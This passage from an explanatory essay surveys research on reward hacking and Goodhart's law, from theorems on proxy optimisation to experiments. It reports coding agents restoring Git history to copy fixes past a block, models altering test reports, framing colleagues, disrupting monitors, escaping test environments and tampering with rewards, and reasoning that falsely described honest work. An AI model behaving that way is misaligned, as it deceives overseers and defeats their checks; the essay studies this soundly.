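With heavy-tailed errors, this hope fails. Suppose the trained model answers as before, except that one answer in a million is a text that the reward model scores at 10 million. The average score rises by 10. If the probability of a score above $x$ falls off as $x^{-3}$, the original model would produce such a text about once in $10^{21}$ answers, and the divergence is roughly

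$$10^{-6} \times \ln\!\left(\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-21}}\right) \approx 0.00003$$

which is almost nothing. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same trick would produce a divergence of about 50 million. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence as close to zero as one likes, while their true value is no higher than the original model's. Training need not end at one of these policies, but the penalty doesn't rule them out.

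They also checked whether real reward models' scores have heavy or light tails. One open reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. The reward model's scores for random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, were more ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only 0.026 at a divergence of 13.35. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

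Light-tailed errors help only if they are also independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. They describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet under strong optimisation, nearly all the selected answers are mediocre ones whose scores are too high by chance, because exceptionally good answers are much rarer.

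### Hackable measures

These models treat errors as random draws. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues instead asked whether a proxy and a true reward ever rank two policies in opposite orders. According to the summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the two rewards are hackable if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

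Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of proxy are unhackable when the true reward varies and the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random with set probabilities. One kind ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same score.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three programs:

| Policy | Proxy score | True reward |
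|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0 |
| Program B | 2 | 6 |
| Program C | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the three programs correctly, so no two of them make it hackable. But the coin toss scores higher than program B on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This happens more generally because a random mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of the programs in it, so both rewards are linear across mixtures. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, one rises while the other falls in some direction.

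However, an agent that maximises this proxy runs program C, which is also what the designer would want. Marklund and colleagues point out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. Since nearly all measures are hackable, a designer learns little from finding out that a particular one is.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker standard for the proxy by comparing the optimised policy with a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. A policy hacks the proxy if it scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the reference is program B, the coin toss is hacking and program C isn't. A proxy can therefore be wrong about many policies and still be acceptable, as long as optimising it produces a policy better than the reference.

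This standard is more useful, but it depends on which reference someone picks. Falling below an excellent reference policy may still leave a useful agent. Nor does a single reference show how bad a bad result is, so Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in the game Minecraft with every block chosen at random and therefore no buildings worth having. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

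$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

In the worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 9 does better than the baseline, so it has not gamed the proxy in a way that matters, however flawed the proxy is. An agent that achieves 7 has undone about a tenth of the existing benefit, and one that achieves 0.5 has undone nearly all of it.

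### Attributes that the measure omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a person who cares about many attributes of the world and an agent whose measure includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper identifies conditions under which optimising the measure indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises the result as showing that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources optimally.

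Suppose an irrigation system has 100 litres of water a day to divide between a lawn and a vegetable bed. The owner values the result at $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, where $x$ is the water for the lawn and $y$ the water for the vegetables, but the system's measure counts only how green the lawn is. The system starts with 20 litres on the lawn and 80 on the vegetables, a split the owner values at 13.4. As it moves water to the lawn, the value rises to a peak of 14.1 at 50 litres, then falls to 13.4 at 80 litres and 10 when the lawn gets everything. If the owner's valuation were $\ln x + \ln y$ instead, the value would fall without limit as the vegetables' share approached zero.

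The system takes water from the vegetables because the lawn can use it and leaving it with the vegetables adds nothing to the score. It needn't be hostile to vegetables to do this. An observer who watched only the first stage of optimisation would conclude that the measure worked.

The result holds only when the attributes compete for resources. If the vegetable bed had its own water supply, omitting it from the measure would do no harm. The measure must also keep rewarding extra water. If the system earned nothing for giving the lawn more than 50 litres, it would have no reason to exceed that amount. An omission is therefore most dangerous when the agent controls many shared resources and its score can always rise a little more.

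### How much a safe measure has to specify

The owner could add the vegetables to the measure, then the hedge, then the neighbour's water pressure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply before a very capable agent could safely optimise the resulting measure.

Their objectives are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its measure counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could fix either loophole after finding it, but can't list all loopholes in advance.

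In the formal model, a true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy $\hat{r}$ before knowing how the world works. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two reference points. Contemporary value is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the result of a highly capable agent optimising an arbitrary reward function, and they expect it to be close to zero and far worse. The designer sets a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$ somewhere between the two. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach that threshold, then

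$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} \left[ V^{\dagger} \log_2 \frac{V^{\dagger}}{b} + (1 - V^{\dagger}) \log_2 \frac{1 - V^{\dagger}}{1 - b} \right]$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $b$ is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains. The attainability $p$ of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be. The formula uses the value of $p$ for the most attainable outcome.

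A simple case shows why low attainability demands so much information from the designer. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, but the agent will find out and then choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer therefore has to supply enough information to put good outcomes at the top of many groups, although the agent will use only one of them.

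With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. The rest depends on attainability:

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
| 0.0001 | One in a million | 5.6 million bits (0.7 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

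The smallest of these figures would fit in a small file. Collecting that much information by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes would take at least 2.3 million answers, because each answer supplies at most one bit. This would be expensive but possible. The largest figure would require about 290 answers from every person alive. Making the baseline term a hundred times smaller multiplies the requirement by only 2.4, but making attainability a million times smaller multiplies it by a million.

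The conclusion that a safe measure is out of reach therefore rests mainly on the attainability figure, which nobody has measured. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might need to list millions or even billions of outcomes, and that specifying just one might take terabytes because an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. But describing one outcome in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If 1% of outcomes were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough to pick one out. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

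In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers write that they used a baseline term of this kind in an early version of the other paper and now consider it problematic. The term depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious.

### Are outcomes really independent?

The bound assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the reward of one gives no information about the others. Human preferences are correlated across outcomes. Someone who hates one power cut will hate most power cuts, so a single sentence about power cuts can express their preferences over an enormous number of outcomes.

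Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of their theorem. They divide outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the attainability of a cell. In a world without chance, this is the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cell.

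How much this helps depends on whether outcomes in the same cell tend to be within reach together. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome is 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. But if the outcomes are always either all within reach or all out of reach, the probability stays at one in a million and the minimum doesn't fall.

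Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and conclude that generalising from one outcome to others is unlikely to solve the designer's problem. Their argument is plausible for outcomes that differ only in details, such as the wording of a log file, but less so for a broad category like "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which an agent could achieve in many ways. But a category that broad would also include outcomes that people would hate for other reasons, so its members wouldn't all have the same true reward. The extension shows that the bound still holds under one form of generalisation, but not how large it is for preferences structured like human ones.

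The theorem also covers only objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that score outcomes alone. It does not cover training a system to imitate human actions or revising the measure while the agent works.

### Limited optimisation

The same paper includes a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximise the proxy outright, they have it choose among policies at random with the probabilities $P$ that maximise

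$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat{r}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores the proxy, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a full maximiser. The theorem requires that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward once the facts about the world are in. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that budget and some positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value.

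The proof uses a very noisy proxy, $\hat{r} = \eta r^* + \text{noise}$, with $\eta$ close to zero. It shows that when $\lambda$ starts to rise from zero, the expected true reward rises at the rate

$$\eta \times (\text{average variance in true reward among the starting policies})$$

which is positive. For example, suppose that two policies look equally good in advance, but one will turn out to be worth 1 and the other 0. The variance is 0.25. With $\eta = 0.1$ and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the proxy carries less than a hundredth of a bit about which is better. A pressure of $\lambda = 0.1$ still raises the expected true reward from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

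That gain is tiny, and the theorem guarantees only that there is some gain. It also applies to a proxy with independent noise, which is a mild kind of flaw. Designers can't use it to work out when further optimisation starts to do harm. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising departures from the original model, but they have to find a suitable limit by experiment.

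### Errors that do no harm

A perfect maximiser finds every error that would raise its score. Training instead changes existing behaviour gradually, and some errors never affect the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this for policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods slightly raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average and slightly lower the probability of the others.

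Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If the proxy gives an output the wrong reward but that reward is below the initial average, training generally moves away from the output anyway. This error can still do harm if the output is the best one available. The second kind is an error about an output that the original model almost never produces. An error's effect on training is proportional to the output's probability, so even a very large error about a very rare output barely matters at first. But the rarity needed to keep the error harmless increases exponentially with training time.

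Some errors even help. Suppose that a model gives a bad answer 90% of the time, a mediocre one 9.9% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, and that their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is about 0.05. In the simplest version of the model, training pushes each answer up in proportion to

$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

The mediocre answer gets a push of 0.0445 and the excellent one 0.00095, a difference of nearly 50 times. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push. Training on a flawed proxy can therefore improve the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

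Their setting has a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact calculations, whereas real training relies on samples. They used the theory to design reward-model ratings that account for how harmful each error is. These ratings typically predicted the trained model's performance better than counting errors did, but the correlation could still be weak.

The faulty grader described earlier shows why the optimiser matters as much as the measure. A fault that affects one output in a billion would ruin an exhaustive search for the highest score, but a short training run that starts from a model that almost never produces that output would probably miss it.

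### From theorems to real systems

Proofs can help diagnose why a system behaves differently from what a theorem predicts, because the system must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. Kwa and colleagues proved that true performance keeps improving under optimisation if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true value. But experimenters had found that true performance declines when training optimises too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues' own tests pointed to light tails, so they inferred that the errors probably aren't independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer worse.

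Proofs can also show that some goals are impossible. A useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable if all stochastic policies are allowed. If errors have heavy tails, a penalty on departures from the original model can't by itself guarantee good behaviour.

A proof doesn't establish whether a particular system meets its conditions. Nobody knows how attainable each outcome is for a coding agent, and a sample of a reward model's scores may miss the extreme ones that matter. *Extinction Risks from AI* makes a similar criticism of the wider literature on Goodhart's law. According to its review, the papers it covers don't directly address which models would be informative about harm on the scale of human extinction.

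The largest gap is that the information bound describes an agent that knows its world completely and maximises its measure perfectly, while developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system isn't explicitly optimising any objective when people use it, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it were. Experiments are needed to show how readily systems find the flaws in a measure during training.

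## What training experiments show

In a training experiment, researchers can train a system on a flawed measure while tracking a second score that represents the intended goal and isn't used in training. Designers of real systems usually don't have such a score, and if they did, they could train on it instead.

### Letting a model stand in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the proxy is a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Tracking the true reward throughout training would take many more judgements, which are expensive, so the researchers replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They defined the intended goal as this model's scores, which they called the gold reward. The gold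 model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for checking.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model as it is, draws $n$ answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With both methods the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

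$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised policy and the original one, whose gold reward is set at 0. The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

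The formulas imply a best point at which to stop. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain has gone at about 7.4 times the divergence. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$:

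| Answers drawn | Divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, drawing 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 takes sixty times as much computing and yields a slightly worse answer with a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they later tested it up to 60,000.

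Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising divergence from the original model had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the training settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the divergence at which its gold reward peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same.

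*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their revised law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

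A gold model only approximates human judgment, so it can share the proxy's errors. If both overrate confident nonsense, for example, the gold reward will keep rising while people would see the answers getting worse.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied their agents' size far more, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

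In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled a car joining a highway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. Suppose ten cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 25 if one car does. Merging gives the eleven cars an average speed of 25, while stopping gives 27.3 because the other ten keep their speed. Stopping therefore earns more reward, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

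Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as agents became more capable. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It is hard to predict by extrapolating from tests on small agents, because their results show little sign of it.

The kind of flaw may affect whether a proxy does harm. Of the four proxies that gave the right considerations the wrong weights, only one did harm. Of the four that scored a different quantity from the intended one, such as speed instead of journey time, three did harm. The one proxy that monitored only part of the road also did harm. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of flaw.

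Greater capability didn't always hurt. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true reward. In the COVID task, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward because that included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason to. Someone who gave that penalty less weight might prefer the larger agent's policy.

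Pan's result and Gao's finding on model size are compatible. A larger agent does more damage when the measure has a high-scoring loophole that a smaller agent can't find or carry out. Writing answers that the measure slightly overrates may not take much skill, so a larger language model would have little advantage at it.

### Coding agents that look up the answer

Pan and colleagues designed the flaws in their experiments deliberately, but agents training for software engineering have also found flaws that developers were trying to remove. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report (2026)*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that learned partly from real programming tasks in public projects. The model works on a copy of the project over many steps and earns a reward for completing the task.

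Software projects keep their history in a program called Git, and that history can contain the fix that human programmers later wrote, which an agent can find and copy. Before training, the Qwen team removed the usual routes to the fix by deleting the project's branches, tags and links to its online copy. Later in training, the agent began to restore the link to the website GitHub or download the project's history again. The team kept the network available for legitimate uses, such as installing software and reading documentation, but blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the agent what it had done wrong.

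When the team trained the agent without the block, it learned by itself to retrieve the correct solution using Git commands. The average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 in training with the block. The team read records of the agent's work and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the gaming.

The comparison shows how the same kind of training turns out with a shortcut open and with it closed. But the block catches only the commands its designers thought of. A rising test score doesn't prove that the agent is working honestly either, because copied fixes also pass the tests. The conclusion therefore depends on the team's own reading of the records.

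Other teams have seen similar behaviour. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report (2026)* describes another model, Qwen3-32B, searching the project history more often as training continued on unrepaired copies. In *Maco-RL (2026)*, agents also copied working code from leftover build files and duplicate folders. The researchers removed these leaks and protected the test files from changes.

Shang and colleagues' result about very rare outputs, which barely affect training at first, may explain why such a shortcut can appear late.

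### When gaming spreads

An agent that copies a fix may have learned only how to use Git, or it may have learned something broader, such as that passing the test matters more than doing the work. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers took the second possibility seriously because of a 2025 experiment. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it started to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

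In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether rewarding a model for gaming its tests could have the same effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design. MacDiarmid's team first made sure the model knew some ways to cheat at programming tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the tricks, such as invented news articles and blog posts, or by describing the tricks in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks worked. One trick ended the program before the tests could fail, and another altered the test report to show a pass.

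Training on the documents alone did not increase the model's overall rate of misbehaviour. The increase came after the model had learned to game the tests during reinforcement learning, which suggests that learning to game them was the cause. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model then misbehaved consistently across the tests, including through sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share its trainers' aims.

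Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. In the version with prompts, they told the models about the tricks and asked them not to use any. All four still learned to use the tricks under most training settings. Broader misbehaviour appeared much less consistently. The table gives results for the version with synthetic documents, in which only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. Each model had two training runs.

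| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from one test. In the first run, framing a colleague contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. When Golechha and colleagues trained models in the same way but with the tricks disabled, the smaller Olmo model still came to misbehave slightly more, so gaming didn't cause the whole increase. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they also found that the documents alone made two of the four models misbehave more.

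The reproduction supports the claim that gaming can lead to other bad behaviour, but not that it reliably does. The models, training tasks and earlier training all differed from Anthropic's, and Golechha and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Unexpectedly, when they penalised divergence from the original model, some models still gamed the tests, but their reasoning falsely described solving the problem properly.

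### Permission to game

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to limit the spread: preventing gaming, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the unwanted behaviour. For example, they might tell the model that any method of passing the tests is acceptable. They leave this instruction out once the model is in use.

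Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't stop the cheating, but it means the model is rewarded for doing something allowed rather than for disobeying its instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit in much the same way, as a smaller gap between what developers intend and what training rewards.

According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team reported that inoculation reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train its Claude models.

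In their own experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the broad misbehaviour came back when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even prompts with the opposite meaning sometimes brought it back, as did seemingly unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the problem.

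*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting (2026)* offers a partial explanation. The prompts that bring back the most misbehaviour put the model into an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. This closeness predicts a prompt's effect better than the similarity of the texts does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* tested a variant in which an invented word marks the context where bad behaviour belongs. Every prompt that contained the word increased misbehaviour, and prompts that negated it often did too.

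These later experiments used different training set-ups from Anthropic's, so they don't overturn the 75% to 90% figure. But they show that a model that rarely misbehaves under standard prompts can still misbehave when given a cue.

### Eighty flawed environments

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when a large part of a model's training rewards gaming the performance measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the work as early research into how misalignment arises. The company had recently disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

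The researchers collected 80 training environments from Anthropic's own production work, rather than inventing tasks or planting tricks, and trained a large Claude model on them. An environment is a task plus the tools the model can use and the grader that scores it. In each one, models had gamed the measure or could do so. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia covered the results in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In simulations, the trained model tried to leave its test environment, attacked other computer systems, altered its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. One simulation copied the circumstances in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

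Before this training, the model did not behave in a comparable way, and neither did Anthropic's released models. The starting model was tested in the same simulations, so a lack of opportunity does not explain the difference.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the trained model behaved no worse than the ordinary version of Claude on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape when someone urged it to. The researchers also found no signs that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task at hand. But when they told it that it would be graded, and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

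### Whether reward becomes the goal

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that the way reinforcement learning works doesn't justify concluding that a model like this one wanted reward. Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that made it notice rubbish, pick it up and head for the bin. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot had such thoughts and they contributed to the action.

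If the robot later works out that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. Its training has built up habits and aims to do with rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't put any away.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward. The argument responds to the usual objection that training should produce systems that pursue reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. For example, if the only red object in a room is the goal, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that head for the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't generally make that their main aim.

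Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He limits his claim to the policy gradient methods described in the previous section, and accepts that reward can become an agent's goal in some cases. The researcher Gwern disagreed about how rare those cases are. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records his argument that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

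Most of the gaming in these experiments fits Turner's account. The Qwen agent copied a fix because copying had been rewarded before, and a habit of searching the project history would explain that without any concern for reward. The agent could also stop the car on the slip road without knowing that it has a reward function.

The Claude model that Qi and colleagues trained is harder to explain as a collection of separate tricks. It tampered with its reward in simulations, its written reasoning expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader, and its behaviour changed when a grader came into view. Separate tricks wouldn't obviously carry over to new situations like these.

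Turner's essay does not rule out such a result, because he acknowledges in it that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Unlike a robot that begins knowing nothing, a language model has already read about rewards, graders and cheating, so training could strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

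### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. What a model writes about its motives isn't conclusive evidence of which one it follows, because it may act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' actions changed.

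Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on synthetic documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model followed the leadership's preferences, the second copy would break the promise more often. If it followed the grader's, the first copy would. If it aimed only to finish the task, both copies would break the promise equally often.

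Højmark and colleagues applied the test to saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from two points in its training. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

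The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases. Across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely to side with the grader on coding style during training, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the documents' effect changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that training simply made the model more responsive to the documents.

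They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. The documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to game tests. Learning to game tests therefore made this model much more responsive to what the grader rewarded.

These results count against any broad claim that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to its grader, but they don't show that models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. As OpenAI notes in its post on the study, this includes a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that present models probably have no such hidden aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that other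 motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The o3 test also didn't offer Turner's choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward.

The late checkpoint's behaviour is worrying for anyone designing a measure, whatever its cause. The checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so such a grader would have given it a high score, and that score would not have shown how it would act under a different grader.

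### Why one model's misbehaviour spread further

MacDiarmid's model misbehaved across a range of tests, while Qi's behaved well unless it could see a grader or a benefit from misbehaving on a graded task. Both models came from Anthropic and learned from gaming their performance measures, so the difference needs another explanation.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the answer may be how a model interprets its own cheating. In Evans's work on insecure code, the misbehaviour did not spread when the user explained that the code was for a security class. Qi's model might likewise have treated gaming as a normal part of passing its training, with no reason to conclude that it was bad in general. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle, but the developers give the model the justification for cheating.

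The blog also discusses a proposal from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from planned behaviour. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, carries over from training to ordinary use because the model does it without thinking. An elaborate plan to beat a grader appears only when a grader is present. This would explain the good behaviour of Qi's model in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't explain why MacDiarmid's model misbehaved more widely.

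The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to psychology. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model a few named tricks for programming tasks, while Qi and colleagues used 80 environments with accidental flaws. The two teams also started from different models. Comparing the studies therefore can't establish which difference mattered. A better test would start from a single model and vary only the number of environments, or only the documents about cheating.

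The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does only in some contexts, and Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only with a cue. A visible grader could be such a cue. If so, how far misbehaviour seems to spread depends partly on which cues the testers include, and good behaviour without a grader is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a new situation that looks like a graded task.

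### From flawed training to ordinary training

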